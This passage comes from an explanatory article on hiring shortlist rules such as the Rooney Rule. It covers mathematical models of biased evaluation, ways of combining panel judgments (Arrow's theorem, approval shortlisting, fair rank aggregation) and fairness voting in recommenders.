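A reserve raises the true quality of the people chosen only if the scores are wrong enough. An employer can also reserve an interview and leave the final decision open. The best-known example is the National Football League's Rooney Rule, which since 2003 has required teams to interview at least one minority candidate for a head-coach vacancy. Companies such as Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft have adopted versions of it. Critics worry that if the strongest candidates all come from the majority group, the rule will replace a better candidate on the shortlist with a worse one.

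### A model of biased scores

*Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models this dispute mathematically. In the model, a committee picks finalists from a majority group and a group affected by bias. It judges the majority's potential correctly but multiplies the potential of everyone in the affected group by a factor *β* below 1, then shortlists the people with the highest resulting scores.

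When a committee's scores are biased, a shortlist rule can raise the true total value of the shortlist, even though it can never raise the total of the scores the committee is already maximising. Suppose the best two majority candidates are worth 100 and 80, and the best affected candidate is worth 90 but is scored at 63. Without a rule, the committee shortlists the two majority candidates. If a rule makes it replace the second of them with the affected candidate, the total it sees falls from 180 to 163, but the true total rises from 180 to 190. If the affected candidate were worth 60, the true total would fall by 20.

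Whether the rule helps on average depends on four numbers:

- *α* is the number of affected applicants for each majority applicant.
- *β* is the bias factor, so a lower *β* means more bias.
- *k* is the number of finalists.
- *δ* describes how far the best people stand out. The chance that someone's potential is at least *t* is 1/*t*¹⁺ᵟ. At *δ* = 1, one person in four reaches 2 and one in a hundred reaches 10. A smaller *δ* makes stars more extreme.

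Potential in both groups follows this same distribution, which Kleinberg and Raghavan chose because a few people produce much of the output in fields such as research and entertainment.

The rule changes the shortlist only when every finalist would have come from the majority. The lowest-ranked finalist then makes way for the best affected candidate. Let *R* be the newcomer's expected true potential divided by that of the person who makes way, given that the committee preferred the latter. The rule raises expected quality exactly when *R* is above 1. With two finalists and many applicants, their formula rearranges to

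*R* = (*α*¹⁻ˢ / *s*) × [(1 + *c*)¹⁺ˢ − *c*¹⁺ˢ − (1 + *s*)*c*ˢ],

where *s* = *δ*/(1 + *δ*) and *c* = *αβ*¹⁺ᵟ.

If there are half as many affected applicants as majority ones, with *δ* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, then *s* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The bracket comes to 1.193 − 0.044 − 0.530 = 0.619, and multiplying by √0.5 / 0.5 = 1.414 gives *R* = 0.875. The newcomer is therefore worth an eighth less on average than the person displaced, even though the committee halves the newcomer's score. The rule improves the shortlist only when *β* is below about 0.35. At *β* = 0.25, for example, *R* is 1.10.

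| Value of *R* when *δ* = 1 | *β* = 0.75 | *β* = 0.5 | *β* = 0.25 | *β* near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of applicants | 0.81 | 1.05 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| Half as many affected applicants | 0.72 | 0.88 | 1.10 | 1.41 |
| A fifth as many affected applicants | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Mild bias does not justify the rule in this model, because a mildly biased committee is usually right when it passes someone over. When the affected group is small, its best member may be weaker than the majority's second best, so the rule can lower the quality of the shortlist even if the committee ignores the group completely. With complete bias, two finalists and *δ* = 1, the rule helps only if *α* is above a quarter.

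The rule can work better or worse when the top candidates are further ahead of the rest (a smaller *δ*). If bias is complete, a small enough *δ* makes the best candidate in even a tiny minority group better, on average, than the majority's second best, so the rule helps. If bias is severe but not complete, very large gaps between candidates mean that the committee shortlists an exceptional minority candidate even without the rule. The minority candidates it rejects are then probably weaker, so the rule can hurt. With *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.1, the rule helps at *δ* = 1 and hurts at *δ* = 0.5.

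An average can also hide how often the rule favours the weaker candidate. With *α* = 0.3, *δ* = 1 and complete bias, *R* is 1.10, yet the newcomer is the better candidate only 41 per cent of the time. The gain comes from a few exceptional newcomers. An employer looking for a brilliant researcher might accept those odds, but one that mainly wants to avoid a poor appointment might not.

The case for the rule is stronger when potential has a ceiling. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the rule then raises expected quality once there are enough applicants, provided that the groups are equally large, there are two finalists, and the bias keeps every affected candidate's score clearly below the maximum. With many applicants, the best people in both groups are close to the ceiling, and the best of one group usually beats the second best of the other. If the rule improves a shortlist of two, it also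 improves a shortlist of three.

These results cover only the shortlist, but employers care about who gets the job. If there is one job and the interview reveals every finalist's true potential, the rule cannot lower the quality of the person hired, however mild the bias. The committee ranks majority candidates correctly, so the best of them makes the shortlist with or without the rule, and the candidate it displaces would have lost to that person anyway. The rule raises the quality of the hire whenever the candidate it adds turns out to be the best. But if the committee is just as biased in the interview, it will still rate the added candidate below every other finalist and hire the same person it would have hired without the rule. The rule's effect on hiring therefore depends on interviews being fairer than screening.

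### Can a shortlist rule reduce the bias itself?

A committee that meets more affected candidates may learn that it has undervalued them. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (Celis, Hays and colleagues, 2020) adds this learning to the model. After each round, the committee discovers the true value of everyone it shortlisted, and its bias shrinks according to how far those values exceeded the scores it gave. Without the rule, bias falls at a rate of roughly 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of applicants. With it, the rate is roughly 1/*k*, where *k* is the length of the shortlist. For 200 applicants and five finalists, the rates are roughly 1/200 without the rule and 1/5 with it. Bias falls more slowly without the rule because a committee that rarely shortlists anyone from the affected group gets almost no evidence that it is wrong.

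They also ran an experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks. Participants repeatedly chose coloured tiles, and the researchers understated the value of one colour before each choice and revealed its true value afterwards. People who had to include a tile of that colour went on to choose more of them than the rule required, with little loss of value.

People are harder to learn about than tiles, because a committee may wait years to see how a hire performs and never finds out about most of the finalists it rejects. Also, in the mathematical model, affected candidates always turn out better than their scores, so no evidence can strengthen the bias.

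*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) reaches a similar result without assuming prejudice. Firms estimate a group's quality from earlier hires. If they underestimate a group at first, they may stop hiring from it and never collect the data that would correct the mistake. When every firm must include a finalist from each group, the total loss from misjudgment over *N* hires grows no faster than √*N*, so the average loss per hire shrinks towards zero. This loss is relative to the best firms could do under the same rule, so it leaves out what they give up by reserving an interview.

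Forcing recruiters' choices can also provoke resentment. *The Backlash of Gender Quotas* (González and Martínez-Marquina, 2026) reports an online experiment in which recruiters who had to hire a woman for one position offered women lower salaries in other positions and were twice as likely to make them no offer. A requirement to hire men had no such effect. A reserved interview may provoke less resentment than a hiring quota because it leaves recruiters free to choose whom they hire. But given this result, it is unsafe to assume that contact with more candidates always reduces bias.

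### People in two undervalued groups

A committee can meet separate minimums for women and for Black candidates while overlooking Black women. For example, a committee might choose four people from eight candidates: two white men, two white women, two Black men and two Black women. In each pair, one person has a true score of 90 and the other 80, but evaluators halve the scores of Black women. If at least two of those chosen must be women and at least two must be Black, the committee gets the highest total on the evaluators' scores by choosing both white women and both Black men. Their true scores total 340, while choosing the best person from each pair would give 360.

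The mistake depends on the pattern of bias. If evaluators halve women's scores and also halve Black candidates' scores, Black women's scores are halved twice. The selection with the highest total by the evaluators' scores is then both white men and both Black women. It includes no white women or Black men, and its true total is again 340.

Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi (2022), in *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, prove that even in large pools, with true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best minimums for single groups can recover only eight-ninths of the value that unbiased selection would achieve. Nearly proportional minimums for every combination of groups recover almost all of it, and the organiser does not need to know how strong the bias is. They cite a Swedish study of fellowship applications in which reviewers gave particularly low scores to women without links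 to the committee, a gap that neither sex nor links alone explained.

Because each candidate belongs to only one combination of traits, setting a minimum for each combination also avoids the loss of substitutability that overlapping groups can cause. But the number of combinations doubles with each added binary trait. Two traits make four combinations, which a shortlist of four can just cover, while five make 32, more than most employers could represent in a year's hiring.

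### Several employers

When there are several employers rather than one, an organiser must decide who works where as well as whom to choose. In the model by Celis and colleagues that the North and South example is based on, every employer ranks candidates by the same score. Deferred acceptance then amounts to letting candidates choose jobs in order of score, highest first, until the places run out.

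When scores are evenly spread from 0 to 1, the representation ratio is about *β* because of where the cutoff falls. If the lowest successful visible score is *t*, a share 1 − *t* of the majority gets in. Affected candidates need a true score of at least *t*/*β*, so their share is 1 − *t*/*β*. If the two groups are the same size and there are as many places as one group has members, the two shares add up to 1, which gives *t* = *β*/(1 + *β*). The majority's selection rate is therefore 1/(1 + *β*) and the affected group's is *β*/(1 + *β*). At *β* = 0.5, the cutoff is one-third, and two-thirds of the majority get in, compared with one-third of the affected group.

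The first-choice ratio is no higher, because affected candidates who do get in choose later. As *β* approaches 0, both ratios fall to zero. The total true value of those hired falls much more slowly, to

2/3 + 4*β*/[3(1 + *β*)²]

of what it would be without bias. Employers lose about 12 per cent at *β* = 0.25 and about 22 per cent at *β* = 0.1. In the limit they hire the entire majority group, whose average score is 0.5, when they could have hired the better half of everyone, whose average is 0.75. That leaves them with two-thirds of the possible value.

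A target for the whole market corrects which candidates get in, but they still choose jobs in order of their biased scores. If bias lowers a candidate's visible score from 0.9 to 0.45, that candidate still chooses after a majority candidate with a score of 0.6, when the popular jobs may already be taken.

Proportional targets at each employer correct for this bias. The organiser divides every employer's places between the two groups in proportion to their size and runs deferred acceptance separately for each group. Bias multiplies every score in the affected group by the same factor, so the order within that group is still correct. The organiser does not need to estimate *β*, and candidates cannot gain by misreporting their preferences. Directly requiring that equal shares of each group get their first choice would be a cruder fix. Celis and colleagues show that it can lower the quality of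 those selected even when the scores are unbiased.

In the test on Indian entrance-exam scores, targets for each course also beat an overall target when the test counted anyone who got one of their top three choices, rather than only their first. The ratio was at least 0.95 with targets for each course, at most 0.7 with an overall target, and at most 0.25 with no target. Because the preferences were simulated, this is evidence about the allocation method under realistic scores and course sizes. It does not show that the exam is biased, or by how much.

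The guarantee applies to large markets and weakens as the number of employers grows relative to the number of places. An employer with one vacancy cannot divide it. The method therefore suits colleges, civil services and large graduate schemes better than a job board full of small firms. An organiser can reserve only part of each proportional share, which leaves employers more choice but reduces fairness.

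### When the assumptions fail

The most important assumption is that both groups have the same true distribution of ability. In the North and South example, employers hired the candidates at 90, 80, 70 and 63 when there was no group rule, and those at 90, 80, 63 and 56 when a rule required equal numbers from each group.

| What the scores mean | True total, no rule | True total, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
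| Evaluators multiplied the second group's scores by 0.7 | 330 | 340 |
| All the scores are accurate | 303 | 289 |

The rule raises the total by 10 points in one case and lowers it by 14 in the other, and the scores look the same in both. An employer that cared only about the total would want to be at least 58 per cent sure of the bias before adopting the rule. It might adopt the rule when less sure if it also thought that past discrimination had held back the second group's scores, but it would then be accepting some loss of quality for the sake of fairness.

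Records of past hiring cannot establish the size of the bias either. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that if a committee has made *m* hires, *N* of them from the affected group, the most likely *β* is [*N*/(*α*(*m* − *N*))] raised to the power 1/(1 + *δ*). Suppose there are half as many affected applicants as others (*α* = 0.5), *δ* = 1, and 3 of 30 hires are from the affected group, where an unbiased committee would be expected to hire 10. The estimate is then 0.47. But the formula assumes that the groups are equally able, so it attributes the whole shortfall to bias.

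Kleinberg and Raghavan show that judging an employer's bias by how well its hires perform can also mislead. A biased employer might be expected to accept only outstanding members of the affected group, but a more biased employer can end up with weaker hires from that group. Suppose two departments each see one candidate from each group, worth 1, 5, 9 or 13 with equal probability. The first hires the affected candidate only if they are more than twice as good as the other, and its affected hires average 10. The second requires them to be more than three times as good, and its affected hires average only 9, because it rejects a 13 competing against a 5.

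Bias may also vary between evaluators. When Celis and colleagues let *β* vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, the fairness results usually changed by no more than 0.05. In another simulation, where evaluators were right on average but less reliable about the affected group, targets at each employer still kept the first-choice ratio above 0.9.

Unreliable evaluation is a bigger problem for policies that only enlarge the pool. *"Soft" Affirmative Action and Minority Recruitment* (Fershtman and Pavan, 2020) models a committee that can either examine a candidate further or look for new ones. If finding new candidates becomes easier, the committee gives up sooner on anyone with a poor first interview. When the committee finds minority candidates harder to judge, a poor interview is weaker evidence about them, so they lose more from not getting a second look. Fershtman and Pavan prove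 that easier search can therefore reduce the chance of hiring a minority candidate, even when the new candidates are mostly from minorities and the committee would rather hire one. They don't estimate how often this happens. If the committee could judge everyone equally well, as in a blind audition, a larger minority share in the pool would always help.

In a field experiment, Fleischman and Saxena's *Distorted Signals* found that job adverts aimed at women led to fewer women being hired, although the applicant pools did not differ in size or skills. This suggests that employers judged the applicants differently, which a shortlist rule would not have prevented.

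Every version of these rules also requires information about each candidate's group. If the first-group candidate with a score of 70 claimed to belong to the second group, a rule requiring equal numbers from each group at each employer would give that candidate the place at North that should go to the candidate with 63. Such false claims are harder to make when group membership requires an official certificate than when candidates report it on a job site's voluntary form.

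### Did more interviews lead to more hires?

Employers like shortlist rules partly because the rules do not dictate who is hired, and American law forbids hiring quotas. The longest record comes from the NFL. Oxford University Press's *"Soft" affirmative action in the National Football League* (2016) describes a study by Cynthia DuBois, who compared the league's head coaches with two groups the rule did not cover, NFL coordinators, who rank just below head coaches, and college football head coaches. Relative to those groups, a minority candidate became 19 to 21 per cent more likely to fill a head-coach vacancy after the rule began. The comparison accounts for changes in attitude across the whole sport, but it cannot separate the rule's effect from that of the public pressure over NFL head coaches that led the league to adopt it.

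A later study in the *American Journal of Sociology* is less encouraging. According to the GW School of Business (2023), it followed 1,300 NFL coaches from 1985 to 2015 and found that racial gaps persisted after the rule. White coaches were no more likely to become head coach than coaches of colour in the same job, but they were almost twice as likely to become coordinators, the job from which about 79 per cent of new head coaches came. Both studies can be right, because a rule can improve the odds for candidates who reach the final stage without helping anyone reach it. James Wade, who co-wrote the later study, suggests applying the rule to more junior jobs.

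The NFL had three Black head coaches in 2003 and three in 2020, according to Andscape's *Can analytics fix the Rooney Rule*. There were six at the start of the 2024 season, and Herring (2026), in *Here Are All The Black NFL Head Coaches In 2026*, again counts three. Because the league has only 32 teams, a few dismissals can undo years of progress.

Andscape also reports that, between 2013 and 2017, teams that interviewed one Black candidate hired a Black coach in 1 of 22 cases, while teams that interviewed two or more did so in 4 of 12. A single interview may be a formality, and interviewing a second Black candidate suggests a real search. But teams that were already keen to hire a Black coach probably interviewed more Black candidates, so requiring a second interview may not have the same effect. The league began requiring teams to interview two minority candidates in 2020.

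In *'I don't want to be the Rooney'* (Rhim, Kahler and Reid, 2026), more than twenty coaches describe their problems with the Rooney Rule, and some see it as rigged against them. The coach Brian Flores is suing the NFL, alleging that teams interviewed him only to comply. A team that has already chosen its coach can quickly satisfy the rule by interviewing a candidate who has no chance of the job, and that candidate loses time and perhaps some dignity. The NFL still has the rule, and *How NFL Teams Earn Extra Third Round Draft Picks Under Rooney Rule* (VAVEL, 2026) describes requirements to hold interviews in person and rewards of extra draft picks.

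A rule can also require so little that it changes nothing. *Why the Mansfield Rule can't work* (2023) describes how American law firms adapted the NFL's idea into the Mansfield Rule, which requires that 30 per cent of the candidates a firm considers for leadership roles come from under-represented groups. OnLabor's *The Rooney and Mansfield Rules* points out that one woman among three candidates is enough to comply, and that the rule also covers searches for mid-level and senior associates, at a time when about 46 per cent of law-firm associates were women. Three names drawn at random from such a pool would include at least one woman about 84 per cent of the time.

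Some policies change shortlists more than hires. In *Behaviorally Designed Training Leads to More Diverse Hiring*, Arslan, Chang and colleagues tested diversity training designed to influence hiring decisions at a global engineering and telecommunications firm. Managers shortlisted more women and more foreign nationals, but the reported increase in hiring was only for foreign nationals.

*Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) explains how an equal shortlist can fail to change who gets hired, even without any bias at the interview. It considers an algorithm that shortlists equal numbers of men and women for a job that mostly men apply for. To shortlist enough women, the algorithm has to include some with lower scores. If the hiring manager ranks people exactly as the algorithm does, those women finish at the bottom of the manager's list and the same people get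 the jobs as before. If the manager's ranking is unrelated to the algorithm's, women get half the jobs. An equal shortlist therefore does less to increase the number of women hired when the two rankings are more alike.

In simulations using past data from eight technology firms, with nearly 800,000 applicants and more than 3,600 vacancies, the effect of equal shortlists on hires varied widely between types of job and was sometimes negligible. As a remedy, the study proposes an algorithm that looks for people whom managers tend to overlook but would still rate highly. In the simulations, it increased the share of women hired with little loss of quality. The firms did not use these shortlists, so the result relies on predictions of whom managers would have hired from them.

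## How should the judgments of several evaluators be combined?

The models of shortlist rules treat a committee as one person with one set of scores. Most hiring panels have several members who disagree, and how they combine their views can determine who gets the job.

### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three interviewers rank the candidates A, B, C and two others rank them B, C, A. The panel uses the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for each rival below them on each list. B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2, so B gets the job. But if C, who finished last, withdraws, A beats B by three points to two and gets the job instead.

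The Borda count also rewards tactical ranking. The two interviewers who want B may think that A is second best. A would have won by 8 points to 7 if they had ranked the candidates B, A, C. By ranking A last, they make B win.

The panel could instead compare candidates two at a time and follow the majority. This puts A first with or without C, but it can also produce a cycle. If one interviewer ranks the candidates A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

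Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method escapes every problem of this kind. With three or more candidates, no rule can turn every possible combination of rankings into a single group ranking and also meet three conditions:

- If every evaluator ranks X above Y, so does the group.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each evaluator orders those two.
- No single evaluator's preferences always become the group's.

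The Borda count fails the second condition. Majority comparisons meet all three, but they do not always produce a ranking.

A panel that ranks three or more people therefore has to accept some fault, usually that a candidate with no chance of being chosen can affect the order of the others. The theorem does not mean that all methods are equally bad, and it applies only to rankings of three or more candidates. If a panel averages marks out of 100, a third candidate cannot change the order of the other two, because that order depends only on the marks those two receive. But the average is meaningful only if interviewers use the scale in the same way. An interviewer who gives marks from 20 to 90 has far more influence than one who gives everybody between 60 and 70.

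### Where to end a shortlist

For a first screen, each panel member can approve or reject each candidate. *Approval-Based Shortlisting* (Lackner and Maly, 2022) compares rules for turning these approvals into a shortlist. In the paper's example, ten evaluators consider eight candidates, who get 10, 10, 9, 8, 6, 3, 3 and 0 approvals.

| Rule | Approvals of those shortlisted | Why the list ends there |
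|---|---|---|
| Fixed number (three) | 10, 10, 9 | It is full |
| Threshold (more than half) | 10, 10, 9, 8, 6 | The next candidate has only 3 |
| First 2-Gap | 10, 10, 9, 8 | The next candidate has 2 fewer approvals |

The First *k*-Gap rule works down the list and stops at the first drop of at least *k* approvals. All three rules take candidates from the top, so they differ only in where they stop.

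| Property | Fixed number | Threshold | First *k*-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never separates candidates who tie | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judges each candidate without regard to the others | No | Yes | No |
| Never separates candidates fewer than *k* approvals apart (*k* above 1) | No | No | Yes |
| Always shortlists somebody | Yes | No | Yes |
| Never shortlists someone whom nobody approved | No | Yes | No |

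If the list were fixed at six, the panel would have to choose arbitrarily between the two candidates with 3 approvals. A threshold avoids this. Lackner and Maly prove that threshold rules are the only ones of this type that judge each candidate independently of the others. This independence makes a threshold easy to explain to a rejected candidate, but a strict panel may have no one to interview.

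The case for the gap rule is that a difference of one approval may be luck. Among rules that always shortlist somebody and never separate candidates fewer than *k* approvals apart, it gives the shortest list. But if three interviewers give four candidates 3, 2, 1 and 0 approvals, there is no gap of two, so the rule shortlists everyone, including the candidate nobody approved. Lackner and Maly show that no rule can avoid this kind of problem when the panel is small. With *n* evaluators and *m* candidates, a rule can always include anyone with unanimous approval, exclude anyone with none and keep together candidates fewer than *k* approvals apart only if *n* is greater than (*k* − 1)(*m* − 1). At *k* = 2, this requires at least as many evaluators as candidates, which few employers have.

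A gap of two approvals is also weak evidence that one candidate is better. If each of ten evaluators has an even chance of approving each of two equally good candidates, the candidates' totals will differ by at least two about half the time. They will differ by at least four only about 12 per cent of the time, but requiring a gap that large makes the lists longer.

Lackner and Maly suggest combining the rules by ending the list at a large gap if one comes early, and otherwise at a fixed length, extended if necessary to include ties. They tested this on 78 votes for the Hugo Awards, which are science fiction prizes. A list of the top seven always included the eventual winner and averaged 7.2 names. Adding a gap rule cut the average only slightly, to 7.05, without losing a winner.

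### Choosing several people under group limits

A panel that fills several places at once may want to limit how many come from each group. Celis, Huang and Vishnoi (2018), in *Multiwinner Voting with Fairness Constraints*, treat this as an optimisation problem. The panel chooses a set *S* of *k* candidates to

maximise score(*S*), subject to *ℓᵢ* ≤ |*S* ∩ *Pᵢ*| ≤ *uᵢ* for every group *i*.

Here score(*S*) measures how much the evaluators like the set, and |*S* ∩ *Pᵢ*| is the number of people chosen from group *Pᵢ*. Each group has a minimum *ℓᵢ* and a quota *uᵢ*. The Rooney Rule, for example, sets a minimum of one. Where the law forbids limits by race or sex, an employer could still set them by skill or specialism.

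The problem is easy if the score adds up individual marks and nobody belongs to more than one group. It is harder if a candidate's value depends on who else the panel chooses. For example, a score might count only each evaluator's favourite member of the set, so a second, similar candidate adds little. Celis and colleagues give a method for scores with diminishing returns like this, when each candidate belongs to only one group. The method achieves on average at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the best possible score, and guaranteeing more is NP-hard.

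If candidates can belong to three or more groups, such as those based on sex, ethnicity and disability, even deciding whether any set meets all the limits is NP-hard. However, the problem is hard only when the number of groups can grow with the number of candidates. A computer can check all 4,845 ways for a panel to choose four people from twenty finalists.

The price of fairness is the score lost by imposing the limits. In one of their examples, 200 voters choose four people from eight. Each voter gives a set one point for every candidate they rank below their favourite member of that set. The highest-scoring set contains every voter's first choice and scores 7 × 200 = 1,400, but all four members are men. If the set must have two men and two women, and two white and two African-American members, half the voters get their second choice instead and the score falls to 1,300, a loss of about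 7 per cent.

The loss is far larger in another example, where overlapping limits permit only one pair, two people whom voters rank last or second to last out of fifty. That pair scores 200. Lowering one group's minimum from one to zero allows the best pair, which scores 9,800. An organiser should therefore test the limits together before announcing them, because each can look harmless alone.

Celis and colleagues also simulated elections with 400 voters, 120 candidates and 12 places, grouping candidates by their area on a map of political opinion. With limits that made the result proportional, the score was 88 to 100 per cent of the best score, depending on the voting rule. Under one common rule, each voter lists 12 favourites and the 12 most-listed candidates win. Without limits, this rule gave few places to the group with the most candidates, because candidates with similar supporters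 split the vote. A hiring panel could overlook a large group of similar applicants in the same way, even if none of its members were prejudiced.

This loss is measured by the evaluators' own scores. If those scores are biased, the set of candidates they rate lower may be the better one, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of shortlists.

### Diversity and representation

Group limits apply to the people chosen, but the people choosing may also belong to groups with different interests, such as engineers and a sales team who might both have to work with a new manager. *DiRe Committee* (Relia, 2021) uses a diversity constraint to require a minimum number of people from each group of candidates, and a representation constraint to require a minimum number from the favourites of each group of voters.

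In an example adapted from Relia, three engineers and one salesperson rank four candidates for two places. Candidates *a* and *b* are men, and *c* and *d* are women. The engineers all rank them *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, while the salesperson ranks them *d*, *b*, *c*, *a*. The Borda count gives *a* 9 points, *b* 8, *c* 4 and *d* 3. The engineers' top two are *a* and *b*, and the salesperson's are *d* and *b*.

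| Pair | Total points | One man and one woman? | Includes a top-two choice of both teams? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 17 | No | Yes |
| *a* and *c* | 13 | Yes | No |
| *b* and *c* | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| *a* and *d* | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| *b* and *d* | 11 | Yes | Yes |

The highest-scoring pair represents both teams but contains no woman. The best pair with a man and a woman leaves out the salesperson. Among the pairs that meet both requirements, two tie for the highest score. Choosing *a* and *d* gives each team its favourite and its least favourite, while *b* and *c* are everyone's second and third choices.

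Relia points out that the constraints differ even when they concern the same trait. Appointing a woman is different from appointing someone whom the women on the panel prefer, who may be a man. Representation also conflicts with the usual aim of a shortlist. Lackner and Maly require that nobody make the list ahead of a candidate with more approvals, which rules out reserving a place for the choice of a minority of the panel. An employer might have reason to represent each team if its teams must each accept a new colleague, but not if it wants the most widely admired candidates.

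### Fair rankings

An employer that fills posts over several months may want a full ranking, so that it can work down the list. A common approach to rank aggregation is to choose the ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance from the evaluators' rankings. The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of candidates that they put in opposite orders. This method still fails Arrow's second condition, so the order of two candidates can depend on where the evaluators rank a third.

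*Improved Rank Aggregation under Fairness Constraint* (Chakraborty, Das and colleagues, 2025) defines a fair ranking as one that has a minimum and a maximum number of candidates from each group in the top *k* places. Suppose A and B belong to one group and C and D to another, every evaluator ranks them in the order A, B, C, D, and the top two must include one candidate from each group. The nearest fair ranking is A, C, B, D. It reverses only the pair B and C, so its distance from each evaluator's ranking is 1.

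It is easy to find the fair ranking closest to a single evaluator's list, but hard to find the one closest overall to several lists. With two evaluators and no fairness rule, either evaluator's own ranking is a best consensus, because no other ranking has a smaller total distance from both. But both rankings may break a fairness rule, and Ando and Yokoi (2026) prove in *Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints* that finding the best consensus under such a rule is NP-hard even for two evaluators.

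Researchers therefore look for fast methods that are guaranteed to come close. A simple one, from 2022, finds the nearest fair ranking to each evaluator's list and keeps whichever has the smallest total distance. That total is at most three times the best possible:

1. Let T be the total distance of the best fair ranking from the *n* evaluators. At least one evaluator's list is within T/*n* of it.
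2. The nearest fair ranking to that list must also be within T/*n* of the list, so it is within 2T/*n* of the best fair ranking.
3. Switching from the best fair ranking to this one adds at most 2T/*n* for each evaluator, or 2T altogether. The total is then at most 3T.

The method is weak because its result stays close to one evaluator's list. Chakraborty and colleagues lowered the factor to 2.881 in 2025 for any fairness rule under which a computer can find the nearest fair ranking. For limits on the top *k* places, they brought the factor as close to 2 as the user likes.

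*Fairness in Aggregation* (Chakraborty, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2026) achieves a factor of exactly 2 for a different measure of distance, the Spearman footrule, which adds up how many places each candidate moves. For example, moving from A, B, C, D to A, C, B, D shifts two candidates by one place each, so the footrule distance is 2. Under Kendall tau, this method guarantees only a factor of 4, so it does not replace the 2025 method.

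These factors permit more than they may seem to. The second and third rankings in this table both meet the fairness rule in the example.

| Fair ranking | Kendall tau distance from each evaluator | Footrule distance from each evaluator | Compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, D | 1 | 2 | Best |
| C, A, B, D | 2 | 4 | Twice as far |
| D, A, B, C | 3 | 6 | Three times as far |

A guarantee of 3 would allow the last ranking, in which the candidate whom everyone ranked last comes first. A guarantee of 2.881 or 2 rules that ranking out but still allows the one that puts C first, so a candidate could lose a job because of such a ranking even when the guarantee holds.

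The methods do much better in practice, although neither test of the 2026 method used job candidates. It came within about 3 per cent of the smallest possible footrule total on rankings of films and about 1 per cent on rankings of American football players.

Employers with only a few vacancies may not need an approximation, because the 2026 paper also gives a fast, exact method under the footrule for choosing and ordering only the top *k*. For each candidate *i* and place *j*, it adds up how far *j* is from the place that each evaluator gave *i*. A linear programme then finds the assignment of candidates to places that has the smallest total distance and meets the group limits. Linear programmes often give fractional answers, such as half a candidate in first place, but Chakraborty and colleagues prove that this one always has a best solution in whole numbers, so the method follows the fairness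 rule exactly.

### Fairness goals as voters

All these methods use fairness to limit what evaluators may choose. Another option is to give each fairness goal a vote, as in SCRUF-D, a system that Robin Burke, Nicholas Mattei and others developed for recommendation services. *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF* (Aird, All and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Each goal has a score from 0 to 1 for how well recent recommendations have met it, a measure of how much the current user tends to like the items it favours, and its own ranking of items.

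When a user arrives, an allocation step decides which goals get a vote. The simplest version picks the goal furthest from its target. A lottery version instead gives each goal a chance proportional to

(1 − fairness so far) × (compatibility with the user)².

Suppose a job board wants to promote rural vacancies and small employers. Rural vacancies have a fairness of 0.6 and a compatibility of 0.5 with the current user, while small employers have 0.9 and 0.8. Multiplying one minus the fairness by the square of the compatibility gives 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 for rural vacancies and 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.064 for small employers, so the rural goal gets the vote about 61 per cent of the time. A third version gives every unmet goal a vote, weighted by the same products.

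The choice step then combines the votes with the recommender's own ranking. It can use the Borda count, compare items two at a time, or add a bonus to the recommender's scores for items that a goal favours. Because the last method uses scores as well as ranks, Arrow's theorem does not apply to it.

In *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation*, Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024) tested three fairness goals at once, each with its own measure, on film ratings and on loans from Kiva, a website where people lend small sums to borrowers around the world. The goals for loans were to place large loans near the top of lists, to give countries with low funding rates more prominence, and to draw a fifth of recommendations from underfunded sectors. Adding bonuses worked best. On the loan data, it scored above 0.9 out of 1 for overall fairness, with no noticeable loss of accuracy.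 The Borda count tended to improve fairness least.

The 2023 experiments, on simulated users and Kiva loans, show two ways the voting can fail. If the system always chooses the goal furthest from its target, and that goal is hard to meet, it can neglect the others. Giving every goal a small weighted vote can also fail when the system compares items in pairs, because the goals' votes rarely agree and are outvoted by the recommender, which has more weight.

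None of these datasets concerned jobs. A job board would have to choose its own goals and targets and decide how much weight to give the recommender. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) left SCRUF-D out of its comparison because the system would have had to be designed and calibrated separately for each of four datasets.

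### A bias that every evaluator shares

Combining judgments can protect candidates from one evaluator's prejudice, but not from a prejudice that the whole panel shares. If four interviewers give a candidate 80 and a fifth gives 40, the average is 72 but the median is still 80. If every interviewer ranks X above Y because of where Y grew up, however, Arrow's first condition requires the combined ranking to place X above Y too.

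Averaging marks from more evaluators can make a bias they share more harmful. Suppose one candidate deserves 80 and another 75, but every evaluator takes 10 points off the first. Each mark also includes an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10. With one evaluator, the better candidate still comes out ahead by chance about 36 per cent of the time. With 25 evaluators, the errors mostly cancel out but the bias remains, so the better candidate comes out ahead only about 4 per cent of the time.

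Lackner and Maly simulated shortlisting by 100 voters, some of whom approved candidates from a disadvantaged set only half as often as they should have. The best candidate was always in that set. None of the rules produced longer shortlists as bias increased, although a longer list would have given that candidate a better chance. Fixed-length lists did best, because a candidate whose score is lowered by bias can still rank among the top few. The gap rule produced longer lists when voters' judgments became more random, but bias can create gaps between candidates' scores as easily as close them.

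As with shortlist rules, a minimum for the disadvantaged group improves the choice only if the bias is real. An employer can't tell whether it is from the evaluators' agreement, and needs information from outside the panel, such as how people it rejected performed elsewhere.

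## What happens when many employers use the same screening tool?

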